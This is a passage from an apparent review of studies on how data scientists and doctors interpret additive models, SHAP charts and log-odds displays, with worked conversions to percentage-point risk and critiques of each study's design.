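| SHAP plots | 42% | 4.6 |
| Interactive dashboard with an EBM | 41% | 3.3 |
| Interactive tool with SHAP | 42% | 4.6 |

Each question had five options, two of them correct, so guessing would have scored 40%. The participants with EBM plots scored barely higher. But they were not guessing, since they chose the implausible wrong option in only 12 of their 120 answers, half as often as guessing would produce. More often they picked an answer that seemed to fit the chart or common sense. Kaur and colleagues attribute this to satisficing, which means settling for the first answer that seems good enough. They think a finished plot makes people feel that they have understood the model, so people stop looking.

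The percentages are not a clean comparison. All the groups could open hints, and the comparison group opened about three of the five on average, twice as many as the people with EBM plots. The hint for at least one question contained the chart that the other groups had already seen. Everyone received $25 regardless of score, so nobody had a financial reason to slow down. The experiment is good evidence that practitioners rush when given a finished plot. It is weaker evidence that the plots are hard to understand, because a person who spends less than a minute on each question may not have read them.

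More experience may not stop people from reading the plots hastily. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 23 data scientists use SHAP plots of a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The 11 novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and the 12 experts 74.2%, a difference that could easily be chance in groups that small. The novices went through the plots thoroughly, while the experts skimmed them for what they thought they needed. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7. In the 2020 survey, by contrast, people with more experience read the displays more accurately and were more reluctant to put the model to use.

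### The same contribution, different changes in risk

One participant in the 2020 interviews admitted to not fully understanding the log-odds values on the SHAP plots, but trusted the tool because it was popular. The participant guessed that log-odds might make effects easier to compare, but they make this harder for anyone who wants to know a probability.

For example, a breathing rate of 32 added 0.8 to the log-odds of death for the invented 78-year-old patient, which raised the risk from 9.1% to 18.2%. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be 50%, the same 0.8 raises it to 69%.

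| Risk before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after adding 0.8 | Risk after | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.6 | −3.8 | 2.2% | 1.2 |
| 9.1% | −2.3 | −1.5 | 18.2% | 9.1 |
| 50% | 0 | +0.8 | 69.0% | 19.0 |
| 95% | +2.9 | +3.7 | 97.7% | 2.7 |

All four patients could have the same breathing rate, and so the same point on the same shape plot, but differ in the total of their other terms. The function that converts log-odds to a probability is S-shaped, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. A small contribution c changes the probability by roughly p(1 − p)c, where p is the risk before c is added. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a risk of 50%, about 0.08 at 9.1%, and about 0.01 at 1%.

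For this reason, no single set of percentage-point labels on a shape plot's vertical axis would be right for every patient. A reader can still tell whether an input raises or lowers the risk, and which of two contributions to one patient's total is larger, since neither depends on the starting point. But the plot alone doesn't show whether a step in the curve matters, because the same step can change one patient's risk by 1 percentage point and another's by 19.

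Statisticians often avoid the problem by describing the odds. A contribution of +0.8 multiplies every patient's odds by exp(0.8), or about 2.2. This is exact, but it is easily misread as "2.2 times the risk". The misreading makes little difference for a patient whose risk starts at 1%, since the risk does rise to about 2.2%, but it would give a patient who starts at 50% an impossible risk of about 110%.

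### Testing AI professionals on log-odds

*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) shows how giving two people the same explanation could mislead them. In its example, a logistic regression predicts a bad outcome, and the model's owner treats anyone with a risk of 50% or more as high-risk. Alice's risk is 10% and Bob's is 25%. Both want to know what will happen if one of their inputs goes up by one unit. The owner tells them both that the coefficient is 1.61, the natural logarithm of 5.

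To use this number, Alice has to work through four steps.

1. Raise e to the power 1.61, which gives 5, the amount by which her odds will multiply.
2. Convert her risk to odds: 0.1/0.9 = 0.111.
3. Multiply by 5, which gives 0.556.
4. Convert back to a probability: 0.556/1.556 = 0.357.

Her risk rises by 26 percentage points to 36%, and she remains low-risk. By the same steps, Bob's odds rise from 0.333 to 1.667 and his risk rises by 37.5 points to 62.5%, which makes him high-risk. He couldn't tell this from the coefficient alone.

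Dervovic and colleagues then tested whether professionals could reason about such models. They invited 101 AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan, their own employer, and analysed the answers of the 36 who completed the training examples and answered enough of the questions. In each of six scenarios, participants saw the coefficients of two small models, a pair of input values and each model's output. One input then changed, and participants had to say whether each output would go up or down and roughly by how much. For the amount, they could choose 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, or say they didn't know.

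One model was always a logistic regression. The other was a linearised version of it, in which multiplying a coefficient by the change in its input directly gives the change in probability. The participants did not know what kinds of models these were or that the two models were related.

| Question | Advantage of the linearised model in the rate of correct answers (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
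| Does the output go up or down? | 3 to 16 percentage points |
| By how much? | 23 to 50 percentage points |

Accuracy on direction differed little between the models because the sign of the coefficient gives the answer in both. For the amount, participants most often answered "don't know" with the logistic model, wrong answers were the next most common, and only a few were right. With the linearised model, most answers were right. When asked which model was easier to use, most participants said neither, 13 chose the linearised model and one chose the logistic model. Many participants therefore answered correctly with the linearised model without finding it easy.

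The test shows that log-odds coefficients don't by themselves convey the size of an effect, even to people who work with models. Such people may still be able to calculate it. The participants had to infer how the models behaved from three training examples, and a professional who knew that a model was logistic could have done Alice's calculation. A doctor who receives a shape plot without an explanation of the axis is in much the same position as the participants, usually with less training.

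The models in the test also had only two inputs, both with straight-line effects. With a GAM, the reader would first have to read two heights from a curve and then do the same conversion. Dervovic and colleagues leave this question to later research. The studies of curves didn't test this either, since Abdul and colleagues' participants read curves in units of money and Kruschel and colleagues' plots had no units. It is still unknown how often people who correctly read the height of a log-odds curve also get the change in risk right.

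### Putting contributions into percentage points

The linearised model in the test was an example of what Dervovic and colleagues propose as a remedy, the linearised additive model. It keeps the trained curves of a GAM without interactions and replaces only the final conversion to a probability. If s is the total on the log-odds scale, the new prediction is

p = 1/2 + s/(2α), with α ≈ 2.5996

and any result below 0 becomes 0, while any result above 1 becomes 1. In practice this means dividing every contribution by about 5.2 and adding the results to one half. A contribution of +0.8 becomes +15 percentage points, and a developer can print that on the axis of the shape plot.

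The formula replaces the S-shaped function with three straight pieces: a flat line at 0, a sloping line, and a flat line at 1. The value of α sets the width of the sloping piece. Dervovic and colleagues proved that, for logistic regression, setting α to 2.5996 gives the smallest squared error of any function made of three straight pieces. The model doesn't need retraining, because the same α works for every dataset.

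For Alice and Bob, a coefficient of 1.61 now raises risk by 31 percentage points. The paper adds this to their original risks and gets 41% and 56%. Strictly, the formula also changes their starting risks, so Alice goes from 8% to 39% and Bob from 29% to 60%. In both calculations, Bob crosses the threshold and Alice does not, as in the logistic model.

The researchers compared logistic and linearised models on public credit and bankruptcy data to measure how linearising affects performance. The AUC did not change for logistic regression and fell by 0.003 for each of two kinds of GAM. But the AUC depends only on the order of the cases, which a straight-line conversion mostly preserves, so a small change in AUC doesn't show that the probabilities are still accurate. The conversion affected the probabilities somewhat more. The typical gap between predicted and actual rates grew by about half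 a percentage point, and the largest gap by about three points.

The approximation fails at both ends of the scale. The linearised model turns every risk below about 7% into exactly 0% and every risk above about 93% into 100%. On data from the lending company Lending Club, this turned about 80% of the GAMs' predictions into certainties. Dervovic and colleagues accept that the method may be unsuitable where the difference between a risk of 97% and one of 99.99% matters.

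In medicine, the low end matters more. In the Ontario records described earlier, 1% of adults died within a year. People with a risk above 7% can make up at most about a seventh of a population whose average risk is 1%, so a linearised version of an accurate model would give at least six adults in seven a predicted risk of zero. The value of α also suits such a population poorly, because it minimises the error with equal weight on all possible totals, including very high ones that hardly any patient has.

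The cut-off also prevents a contribution from changing the predicted risk by the same amount for every patient. A patient at the invented hospital model's baseline of −3.0 has a risk of 4.7%, but the linearised total is −7.7%, which the cut-off raises to 0. Adding +0.8 should raise the risk by 15 percentage points, but half of that only brings the total up to zero, so the prediction rises to just 7.7%.

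Dervovic and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the problem. A developer can set a floor slightly above 0 and a ceiling slightly below 1, which avoids false certainty but still gives all low-risk patients the same number. Or the developer can increase α, which widens the sloping part but makes the fit worse elsewhere. Distinguishing risks down to 1% would require an α of about 4.6, and the 78-year-old patient's risk of 18.2% would then appear as 34%.

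## What doctors understood when they were tested

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) asked practising doctors in Münster, Germany, questions about plots from a GA2M and marked their answers. Other researchers had called such models intelligible without testing them on people, which the team considered unacceptable for a model meant for hospitals. They wanted doctors to be able to validate a model once and then use it without checking every prediction, so their test imitated a validation.

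### Twelve doctors and eight functions

The model predicted whether an intensive care patient would die in hospital, using data from the first 48 hours of the stay. The data came from MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the Boston database described above. For each of 17 measurements, such as heart rate, the model used the average over the 48 hours and the standard deviation, which measures how much the readings varied. Each of these 34 inputs had its own curve, and the researchers also kept 34 heat maps.

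Limiting the model to 34 inputs lowered its AUC to 0.850, from 0.872 for a GA2M with 714 inputs. But a logistic regression on the same 34 inputs reached only 0.794, so curves improved accuracy much more here than in the Ontario records.

A machine-learning researcher, a specialist with a research background and a doctor with expertise in medical teaching chose eight functions for the test. Each row of the table has one function that agreed with medical knowledge and one that contradicted it.

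| Kind of plot | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Curve for an average | Respiratory rate; blood pH |
| Curve for a standard deviation | Oxygen saturation; heart rate |
| Heat map of two averages | Motor response on a coma scale and systolic blood pressure; heart rate and temperature |
| Heat map of an average and a standard deviation | Motor response and variation in oxygen saturation; inspired oxygen and variation in pH |

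Twelve doctors from the university hospital's department of anaesthesiology and intensive care volunteered. Four had a research background, four were specialists, and four were residents. A ten-minute video introduced machine learning, the mortality model and the two kinds of plot, and went through a sample questionnaire. The doctors then filled in a paper questionnaire while viewing the plots on a computer. They could point the mouse at part of a plot to see its exact value.

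For each function, the doctors had to:

1. read the contribution at a given input value, or pair of values;
2. find an input value, or pair, with a given contribution;
3. judge three to five yes/no statements, such as whether an average of 35 breaths a minute goes with a lower risk than 30;
4. decide whether to include the function in the model;
5. rate how certain they were of understanding it, on a seven-point scale, and write down what had helped or hindered them.

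### Scores on the reading questions

| Group | Correct when reading values | Correct on yes/no statements |
|---|---|---|
| Research background | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Specialists | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Residents | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| All twelve doctors | 0.91 | 0.83 |

Most mistakes in reading values were small, such as rounding errors or reading a neighbouring bin. Hegselmann and colleagues considered the value-reading questions easy and included them mainly to familiarise the doctors with each plot. The yes/no statements are a better test because they cover the properties of a function that the team thought a doctor must understand.

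Some of the doctors' 0.83 score on the yes/no statements may come from guessing, which alone would score 0.5. If the doctors knew the answers to a share k of the statements and guessed the rest, getting half of those right, then k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.83, so k = 0.66. On this assumption, they understood about two-thirds of the statements (78% for the specialists and 56% for the residents). If mistakes were spread evenly, a doctor would get all four statements about a typical plot right slightly less than half the time (0.83⁴ ≈ 0.47).

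Hegselmann and colleagues found no large difference between how well doctors did on functions that contradict medical knowledge and on those that don't. This is good evidence that the doctors were reading the plots, because if they had answered some statements from medical knowledge instead, they would have done worse on the functions that contradict it. The study also found no large difference between curves and heat maps.

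The paper reports an overall score of 0.83 ± 0.02. That margin would be right if the 360 answers were independent, but they came from only twelve people, who each judged the same 30 statements, so the real uncertainty is larger. The differences between groups are even less certain, because one unusually good or bad reader could noticeably change the average of a group of four.

### How certain the doctors felt

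The median rating across all the doctors was "certain", the second-highest of the seven options. The doctors with a research background had the same median. The paper gives the specialists' median as between "certain" and "slightly uncertain", and the residents' as "slightly uncertain".

"Slightly uncertain" is probably a slip for "slightly certain". A median falls between two options when the two middle answers differ, and no answer can lie between those two. The labels as printed would therefore mean that none of the specialists' 32 answers was "neutral" or "slightly certain", the two options in between, which is unlikely. With either label, the residents were the least confident, particularly about the first two plots they saw. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest that confidence grew with practice.

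The doctors' confidence did not closely match their accuracy. Those with a research background were the most confident but scored lower than the specialists on both kinds of question. Hegselmann and colleagues warn that doctors may overestimate how well they understand GAM functions. The data scientists who studied EBM and SHAP displays also rated their understanding highly while missing most of the planted faults, though the doctors' answers were considerably better than theirs.

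### Which functions to keep

Validating a model requires a decision about each function, and on this the doctors hardly agreed at all. Hegselmann and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, the share of pairs of doctors who gave different answers about the same function. Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the answers didn't depend on which function the doctors were looking at. Alpha is 1 if everyone agrees, 0 if they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that. For example, if doctors keep two-thirds of the functions at random, two of them will disagree 2 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 44%, of the time. If they actually disagree 22% of the time, alpha is 0.5.

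| Group | Alpha | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Research background | 0.21 | −0.21 to 0.52 |
| Specialists | −0.06 | −0.22 to 0.08 |
| Residents | −0.12 | −0.29 to 0.02 |
| All twelve doctors | 0.01 | −0.07 to 0.10 |

One doctor's decision about a function was therefore almost no help in predicting another's. The intervals for the three groups are too wide to show whether doctors with a research background agreed more than the others. The paper does not report how many doctors kept each function, and readers cannot work this out from alpha alone.

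Hegselmann and colleagues had expected low agreement because the question leaves much room for interpretation. They think the doctors had different standards. Some included many functions and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others accepted only functions that matched their medical knowledge.

Different standards alone probably don't explain an alpha this low. Suppose six of the doctors had kept all eight functions, and the other six had kept only the four that the team considered medically sound. The doctors would then agree on four functions and split evenly on the other four. The average disagreement would be 27%, against 38% expected by chance, so alpha would be 0.28. The actual alpha is well below this, and the upper end of its interval is 0.10. The doctors must also have disagreed about which functions were sound. The team that chose the functions also found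 this hard to judge, and decided to call a function contrary to medical knowledge only if it clearly contradicted that knowledge in a relevant range.

The wording of the question may have added to the disagreement. Doctors had to decide whether to include the function "for in-hospital mortality prediction," but the question did not specify who would use the prediction. As the asthma case showed, a curve that reflects past treatment can be right for forecasting deaths but dangerous for deciding on care. Two doctors who both read such a curve correctly could reasonably disagree about including it.

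This result matters more for medicine than the reading scores, because two hospitals that have different doctors validate the same GA2M may end up with different models, even if both doctors read every plot correctly.

### What hindered the doctors

The doctors' written comments were mostly about the shapes and the display. The most common positive comment, made nine times, was that the plots were easy to use and interpret. Five comments praised straight-line relationships, and five praised the mouse-over values. The table lists the most common complaints.

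| Complaint | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Heat maps with a weak signal and no sharp borders | 7 |
| Risk that fluctuates with small changes in the input | 7 |
| Parts of a function contradict medical knowledge | 6 (4 in the paper's main text) |
| Bins too small to distinguish or find with the mouse | 5 |
| Odd behaviour at very high or very low values | 5 |
| Slow search for a particular value in a heat map | 4 |

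The complaints about fluctuation fit the finding that readers rate curves with more kinks as harder to read. Both the tiny bins and the odd extremes arise because the software split each input into up to 256 bins with equal numbers of patients. A bin can therefore be too narrow to see where patients are plentiful, while a wide bin where they are scarce assigns the same risk to very different patients, including those with extreme values. The researchers limited these problems in the test by asking the doctors to read values only from visible bins.

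The heat maps looked weak partly because they shared a scale with the curves, whose contributions were much larger. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest giving heat maps their own scale and fewer bins. A separate scale would make the patterns easier to see, but a doctor who didn't notice the different scale could think a minor interaction mattered as much as age.

They also recommend involving clinicians when choosing and preparing the inputs. Doctors rarely think about the standard deviation of a patient's oxygen saturation, and one participant wrote that this made it hard to reach a clinical judgement. Some inputs, such as the standard deviation of height, made no sense, and the team excluded those and several others from the test. The eight functions tested were therefore probably easier to understand than eight chosen at random from the model's 68.

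### The axis label and other gaps

The questionnaire labelled the contributions "log10-odds", but they must be ordinary log-odds, which use natural logarithms. The paper converts the model's baseline of −2.48 to a probability of 7.71%. Natural logarithms give 1/(1 + exp(2.48)), or 7.7%, whereas base 10 would give 1/(1 + 10^2.48), or 0.33%.

A doctor who trusted the label would overestimate every effect. In one question, oxygen saturation contributed 0.150 to the patient's score. On the true scale, this multiplies the odds by 1.16 and raises the patient's risk from the baseline to 8.9%. On the printed scale, it would multiply the odds by 1.41 and raise the risk to 10.6%. The wrong label did not affect the doctors' test scores, because none of the questions required a probability. Only one doctor commented that the log-odds were hard to interpret, and another found it confusing that low risks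 were negative numbers.

The questions also used the phrase "the associated risk of in-hospital mortality" for a single contribution, although the patient's risk depends on the sum of all the contributions. A doctor could answer correctly and still believe that the height of the curve was the patient's own risk. Many of the yes/no statements were about whether a value "is associated with" a higher risk. The answer key was based on the plot, so for a suppressor variable the answer marked correct would be false of the actual patients.

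Hegselmann and colleagues conclude that doctors can interpret GA2Ms, depending on how complex the functions are. Their results support a narrower claim, that doctors can read most of the important features of selected plots after a short introduction and without time pressure. The study had no comparison model, so it can't show that doctors understand a GA2M better than a logistic regression or a black box with SHAP charts. The doctors made no decisions about patients. They worked in the same department as four of the six researchers, which may have made their comments kinder. They also answered the questionnaire in English, although they spoke German. Hegselmann and colleagues acknowledge the small sample, the language problem and their use of their own questionnaire.

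### Reviewing a whole model in four hours

Two years later, some of the same researchers had clinicians review every function of a new model. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) trained an EBM to predict which patients would return to intensive care, or die, within three days of leaving it. The data covered 15,589 stays at the Münster hospital, of which 5.7% had this outcome. A selection procedure reduced 1,423 candidate inputs to 80 curves and added five heat maps.

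The reviewers were a senior physician from the intensive care units, a senior physician responsible for the department's data, and the model's developer. They agreed beforehand on four kinds of problem, then discussed each function for about three minutes on average. A function could have more than one problem.

| Problem | Functions with the problem | Removed functions with the problem |
|---|---|---|
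| Not interpretable | 17 | 10 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| Artefact of how the hospital collected the data | 8 | 6 |
| Reflects unfair differences in care | 0 | 0 |

They removed 18 functions in all and kept 15 others despite finding problems in them. One of those 15, the function for age, has a peak at 60 that nobody could explain.

The best find concerned partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot. One of its curves predicted a lower risk for patients whose highest value in the last three days was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. The display included histograms of the patients' values, which the 2020 test had left out for simplicity. The team realised from the histograms that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure in 2019, so the curves would not apply to future patients. They removed all five functions for this input. Nobody had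 raised the problem before the review, and recognising it required knowledge of the hospital.

The team also removed all five heat maps, although they ranked as the five most important functions in the model. The team could see what each map showed but not what it meant clinically, because doctors do not normally think about combinations such as a patient's age and the variation in the blood's acid–base balance. Doctors in the 2020 test had done roughly as well on yes/no statements about heat maps as on those about curves, so reading a heat map correctly is evidently not enough to judge whether it belongs in a model.

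Hegselmann and colleagues say the review improved accuracy on patients from the most recent year, which they had kept out of training, but whether it did depends on the comparison. Their main measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises what share of a model's alarms are correct across all alarm thresholds. A model with no predictive ability would score about 0.06.

| Model | Precision–recall area | AUC |
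|---|---|---|
| 80 curves and five heat maps, before review | 0.113 | 0.646 |
| 80 curves, before heat maps were added | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| 67 curves, after review | 0.119 | 0.680 |
| Boosted trees with all 1,423 inputs | 0.123 | 0.665 |
| Logistic regression with 130 inputs | 0.092 | 0.587 |

The reviewed model did better than the version with heat maps but no better than the 80 curves alone. Removing the heat maps therefore accounts for the gain, and removing 13 curves may have slightly reduced accuracy. The differences are small compared with the variation in scores between training periods, which was typically about 0.02. As with the edits to the pneumonia model, a small loss in accuracy would not show that the team was wrong.

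The team's comments help explain why the twelve doctors had disagreed. Most functions had at least a trace of one of the four problems, so the reviewers had trouble deciding which to remove. They agreed to remove a function only if the problem was clear and affected many patients, but conceded that this rule was vague and another team would probably choose differently. They also found it unnatural to consider one measurement at a time, since doctors normally combine many measurements with the patient's history.

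The reviewers noticed that they tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence. When a function was hard to interpret, they were also more inclined to assume that the algorithm had found something useful, which made removing the function harder to justify. Both habits could undermine a validation. The selection procedure may also have dropped inputs whose curves would have shown the reviewers a problem.

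Reviewers can edit part of a curve and keep the part that is sound, though this also gives them more to disagree about. In the sepsis session that Wang and colleagues describe, the physician smoothed out dips in the curve for respiratory rate but chose not to replace the section with a straight line, because that would have erased a plateau at moderately raised rates. Such rates are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis.

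### What modellers think doctors want

Modellers usually decide what doctors will see, but an earlier study suggests that modellers are poor judges of what doctors find convincing. In *What is Interpretable?*, Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018) trained a neural network to predict whether patients with heart failure would die within a year. They showed 14 doctors different combinations of information about the network, and the doctors rated their confidence in it. Thirty machine-learning experts saw the same material and predicted the ratings an average doctor would give.

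The experts expected doctors to be most confident when shown the data, the accuracy figures, and two kinds of simplified approximation of the network (linear models and decision trees), but not how the network was trained. Doctors rated four other combinations higher. They rated the linear approximations as the least useful item, while the experts had expected these to be about as convincing as the trees. The experts also thought the training details would matter little, but doctors valued them almost as much as the description of the data.

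For individual patients, the doctors' confidence rose most when they could change a patient's characteristics and see how the predicted risk changed. Learning whether the patient had survived added little. The experts had predicted the reverse. More general information did not always help, since the longest combination received lower ratings than some shorter ones.

Lahav and colleagues say they need more participants before the results can be statistically significant. Their method showed the better-rated combinations more often as answers came in, so the ratings for the others rest on even fewer responses. The doctors' dislike of linear approximations may not apply to the exact curves of a GAM, and the study measured confidence, not understanding. The results still give developers a reason to ask doctors which display they prefer before choosing one.

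*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a later study that found a related difference. In that study, the developers of a tool for predicting a complication of brain haemorrhage cared mainly about whether people could interpret the model, while clinicians wanted to know whether its output was clinically plausible.

### Later tests with clinicians

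No later study appears to have asked clinicians to read a GAM's curves and marked their answers. Gambetti and colleagues reviewed 31 studies in which people evaluated explanations of clinical models. More than 80% used post-hoc explanations, and only two used inherently interpretable models. Most had fewer than 25 clinicians. The review omits the 2020 Münster test, so its count is incomplete.

One of the two, by Brennan and colleagues (2019), did involve a GAM. Physicians estimated the risk of complications after surgery, then could revise their estimates after seeing those of a program called MySurgeryRisk. *Building an automated, machine learning-enabled platform for predicting post-operative complications* explains that the program used a GAM for each complication and a random forest for deaths. The physicians classified patients' risk better after seeing its output, by 12% for kidney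 injury and 16% for admission to intensive care. But they saw a predicted risk and the three inputs that contributed most, not the GAM's curves, and the improvement could have come from the prediction alone.

The other study, by Gombolay and colleagues (2024), gave clinicians several kinds of explanation for a neurology model. The clinicians considered decision trees the easiest to understand. But those who found the explanations clearer tended to perform worse, which is another reason not to treat a doctor's confidence as evidence of understanding.

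Two studies from 2026 resemble medical practice more closely, but what they tested is less like a shape plot. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians each assessed ten patients with lung cancer, first alone and then with a model's prediction and a SHAP chart. One task was to predict whether treatment would control the disease, using a logistic regression as the model. With the prediction and chart, physicians identified 87% of the patients whose disease was controlled, up from 72%. Their overall accuracy rose from 57% to 65%, though they became slightly worse at recognising patients whose disease was not controlled. Because they received the prediction and the chart together, the result does not show whether the chart helped.

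Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, compared three types of post-hoc explanation for a neural network that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate. The 39 nurses and physicians responded best to attributions, which are signed numbers like those SHAP produces, so clinicians may also welcome a list of each patient's contributions from a GAM. But the participants rated their own understanding, and in the Münster study the doctors who rated themselves highest were not the ones who read the plots best.

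## Ways to explain an additive model to someone who cannot read its curves

Developers who expect readers to struggle with shape plots can give them something easier, such as a sentence, a bar chart or a program that answers questions. These can help where a plot can't, such as by converting a contribution into percentage points for one patient. But they can also introduce errors that the plot doesn't have, depending on how closely they follow the model's calculation.

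### Exact, simplified and approximate layers

| Layer | How a developer makes it | Examples for a GAM |
|---|---|---|
| Exact restatement | Puts the model's own numbers into another form | A bar chart of one patient's contributions; if-then rules that give the same answers |
| Simplified version | Leaves out or alters part of the model | The six largest of 4,456 contributions; smoothed curves; a straight line in place of the S-shaped conversion to a probability |
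| Black-box approximation | Feeds in inputs, records the outputs and describes the pattern | LIME; a formula that a language model fits to the outputs |

A simplified model's display shows exactly how the predictions are made if that model also makes them. Abdul and colleagues' simplified GAMs and Dervovic and colleagues' linearised models meet this condition when used as intended, because they are meant to replace the original model. If a hospital kept the original for its predictions and showed doctors the simpler curves, those curves would only approximate the model in use.

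If-then rules can reproduce a GAM's yes/no predictions exactly. In their work on lenders who keep their models secret, Zhong and colleagues describe how to turn a GAM with few steps into a decision tree. Each level of the tree tests one input, with a branch for each step of that input's curve. A branch can end early once the remaining inputs can't change the yes/no answer. In the invented hospital model, a systolic blood pressure of 135 guarantees a prediction of survival, so if the tree tests blood pressure first, that branch ends at once. A doctor can follow this rule without using log-odds.

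Three curves with four steps each can produce up to 64 rules, which a person could still read. But 46 curves with ten steps each could produce up to 10⁴⁶ rules. The rules also give only the yes/no answer, not the risk of 18.2%.

### What SHAP adds to a GAM

On the log-odds scale, SHAP divides the prediction of a GAM without interactions into numbers that the model already contains.

Let S be a set of inputs whose values are known. The usual SHAP calculation fixes those inputs at the patient's values, fills in the others from a background sample of patients, and averages the resulting totals. For a GAM, the average is

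v(S) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) for inputs in S + Σ mean(fⱼ) for inputs not in S

Adding input i to the set replaces its average contribution with the patient's own:

v(S and i) − v(S) = fᵢ(xᵢ) − mean(fᵢ)

The right-hand side does not depend on S. SHAP averages this difference over every order of adding the inputs, so the SHAP value is also fᵢ(xᵢ) − mean(fᵢ). (Another version of SHAP fills in the unknown inputs with values typical of patients who share the known ones. Learning a patient's age then also changes the expected contribution of breathing rate, so the result holds only if the inputs are independent.)

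If the curves are centred on the same patients, each curve's average contribution is zero and the SHAP values equal the contributions read from the curves. For the 78-year-old patient, they are +1.0 for age, +0.8 for respiratory rate and −0.3 for blood pressure. If the developer had drawn the age curve 0.5 higher and lowered the intercept to match, the plot would show +1.5 for age, but SHAP would still give +1.0. SHAP therefore sets a baseline for the contributions but adds no new information.

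With a pairwise interaction, SHAP loses information. For a term f₁₂, the first input's share is

½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(1 and 2) − v(2)]

where each v is the average value of that term alone. If the heat map averages zero overall and along every row and column, only v(1 and 2) is left, so each input gets half of f₁₂. In the invented model with a heat map for age and respiratory rate, the patient's +0.1 raises the SHAP value for age to +1.05 and for respiratory rate to +0.85. The total is still right, but a reader can't tell how much of the +1.05 comes from age alone. Another patient aged 78 who breathes more slowly could have a different SHAP value for age.

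On the probability scale, the change in risk attributed to each input depends on the order in which inputs are added, even without interactions, because the conversion from log-odds is S-shaped. The table shows the calculation for the same patient, using the model without the heat map. For simplicity, it replaces the background sample with a single reference patient whose contributions are all zero and whose risk is 4.7%.

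| Input | Contribution (log-odds) | Change in risk, depending on the order (percentage points) | SHAP value (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | +1.0 | +5.6 to +13.2 | +9.1 |
| Respiratory rate | +0.8 | +4.0 to +11.2 | +7.3 |
| Blood pressure | −0.3 | −1.2 to −4.9 | −2.9 |

The SHAP values add up to the rise from 4.7% to 18.2%. Unlike a log-odds plot, they use units that doctors and patients know. But they apply only to this patient and this reference.

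### Giving reasons in words

Doctors don't usually give patients reasons as signed numbers. In *From Interpretability to Clinically Relevant Linguistic Explanations*, Berman, Gregoromichelaki and Parai (2025) generated reasons in words for Dialogue Support, a program that Swedish spine clinics use to predict whether a patient will be satisfied a year after surgery, how much pain will remain, and how long the hospital stay will be. A doctor and patient look at it together during a consultation of about 20 minutes. The researchers' new version has 12 models, one for each outcome in each of four diagnoses. All are linear, so every shape function for a numerical input is a straight line. They are not very accurate, with AUCs between 0.62 and 0.69 for satisfaction and pain.

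To learn how doctors and patients give reasons, the researchers searched the transcripts of 220 Norwegian consultations for the word "why" and read a Swedish textbook on talking with patients. They selected two dialogues from each source, 88 utterances in all, and analysed them using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's theory of argument. In this theory, a claim such as "you have a cold" rests on data, the facts of the case, such as a runny nose. A warrant is the general rule that connects the data to the claim, in this case that a runny nose is a symptom of a cold.

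In the four dialogues, speakers gave at most three facts for each claim. They hinted at the rule linking the facts to the claim but rarely stated it. For example, a doctor who described a patient's oxygen level as "a bit lower than one would expect" was implying that low oxygen can be a sign of lung disease. Speakers also gave reasons against claims. Four dialogues are too few to show how doctors usually talk, but they were a reasonable basis for the program's design. The program initially shows up to three factors in favour of a good result and three against, in words that hint at the rules. Users can open a panel to read the full rules.

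For a numerical input such as back pain, the program forms a phrase in four steps.

1. Find the average value, x̄, among past patients with the same diagnosis.
2. Calculate b(x − x̄), where x is the patient's value and b is the slope. (This is the SHAP value for a linear model.)
3. Classify the patient's value as zero, low (above zero but below x̄) or high (x̄ or more).
4. Look up the phrase for that level, such as "relatively mild back pain" for low, and list it as a positive or negative factor according to the sign from step 2.

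Someone who sees "relatively mild back pain" among the positive factors will infer that the patient has less pain than average and that less pain improves the predicted outcome. Both inferences are correct if the link function keeps totals in the same order, as the usual ones do. The program uses "mild" only when x is below x̄, which makes x − x̄ negative. Since b(x − x̄) is positive, b must be negative, so less pain always improves the predicted outcome.

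The proof doesn't extend to inputs with three or more categories. A reader who sees "treated at university hospital" can't tell whether a public or a private clinic would have been better. Berman and colleagues didn't address this problem because few such inputs were among the most predictive. But "treated in private clinic" was the most common positive phrase in their count, appearing for 46% of past patients.

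The chart that accompanies the phrases is less exact. It starts at the average patient's probability of a good result, adds a bar for each factor and ends at this patient's probability. But the bars show contributions on the model's internal scale, because the chart ignores the link function. The researchers judged greater precision unnecessary and put no scale on the bars. A reader can rely on a bar's direction and relative length, but can't read its length as percentage points.

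The general rules do include percentage points. One is "The less back pain, the higher the calculated probability of a successful outcome", with a difference of up to 13 points. The program calculates this figure at the steepest slope of the S-shaped curve, where the probability is 50%, so it is an upper limit. If the figure compares the worst pain with none, a patient who would have a 90% chance of success with the worst pain would gain only about 5 points by having none.

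Four surgeons who already used Dialogue Support tried an early version, three at a workshop and one alone. One of the four was an author of the paper, but she had not helped develop the prototype or organise the workshop. The surgeons wrote short answers to an imagined patient who had asked for the reason behind a prediction. One wrote that the patient's chance of being satisfied was 76%, 10% worse than average, and mentioned long-standing back pain, other illnesses and age. Berman and colleagues thought the surgeons had understood the phrases as intended, and nobody criticised the wording of the patient-specific reasons. The surgeons suggested wording the general rules more positively and sorting them by size of effect. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the workshop did not test comprehension with marked questions and no patients took part.

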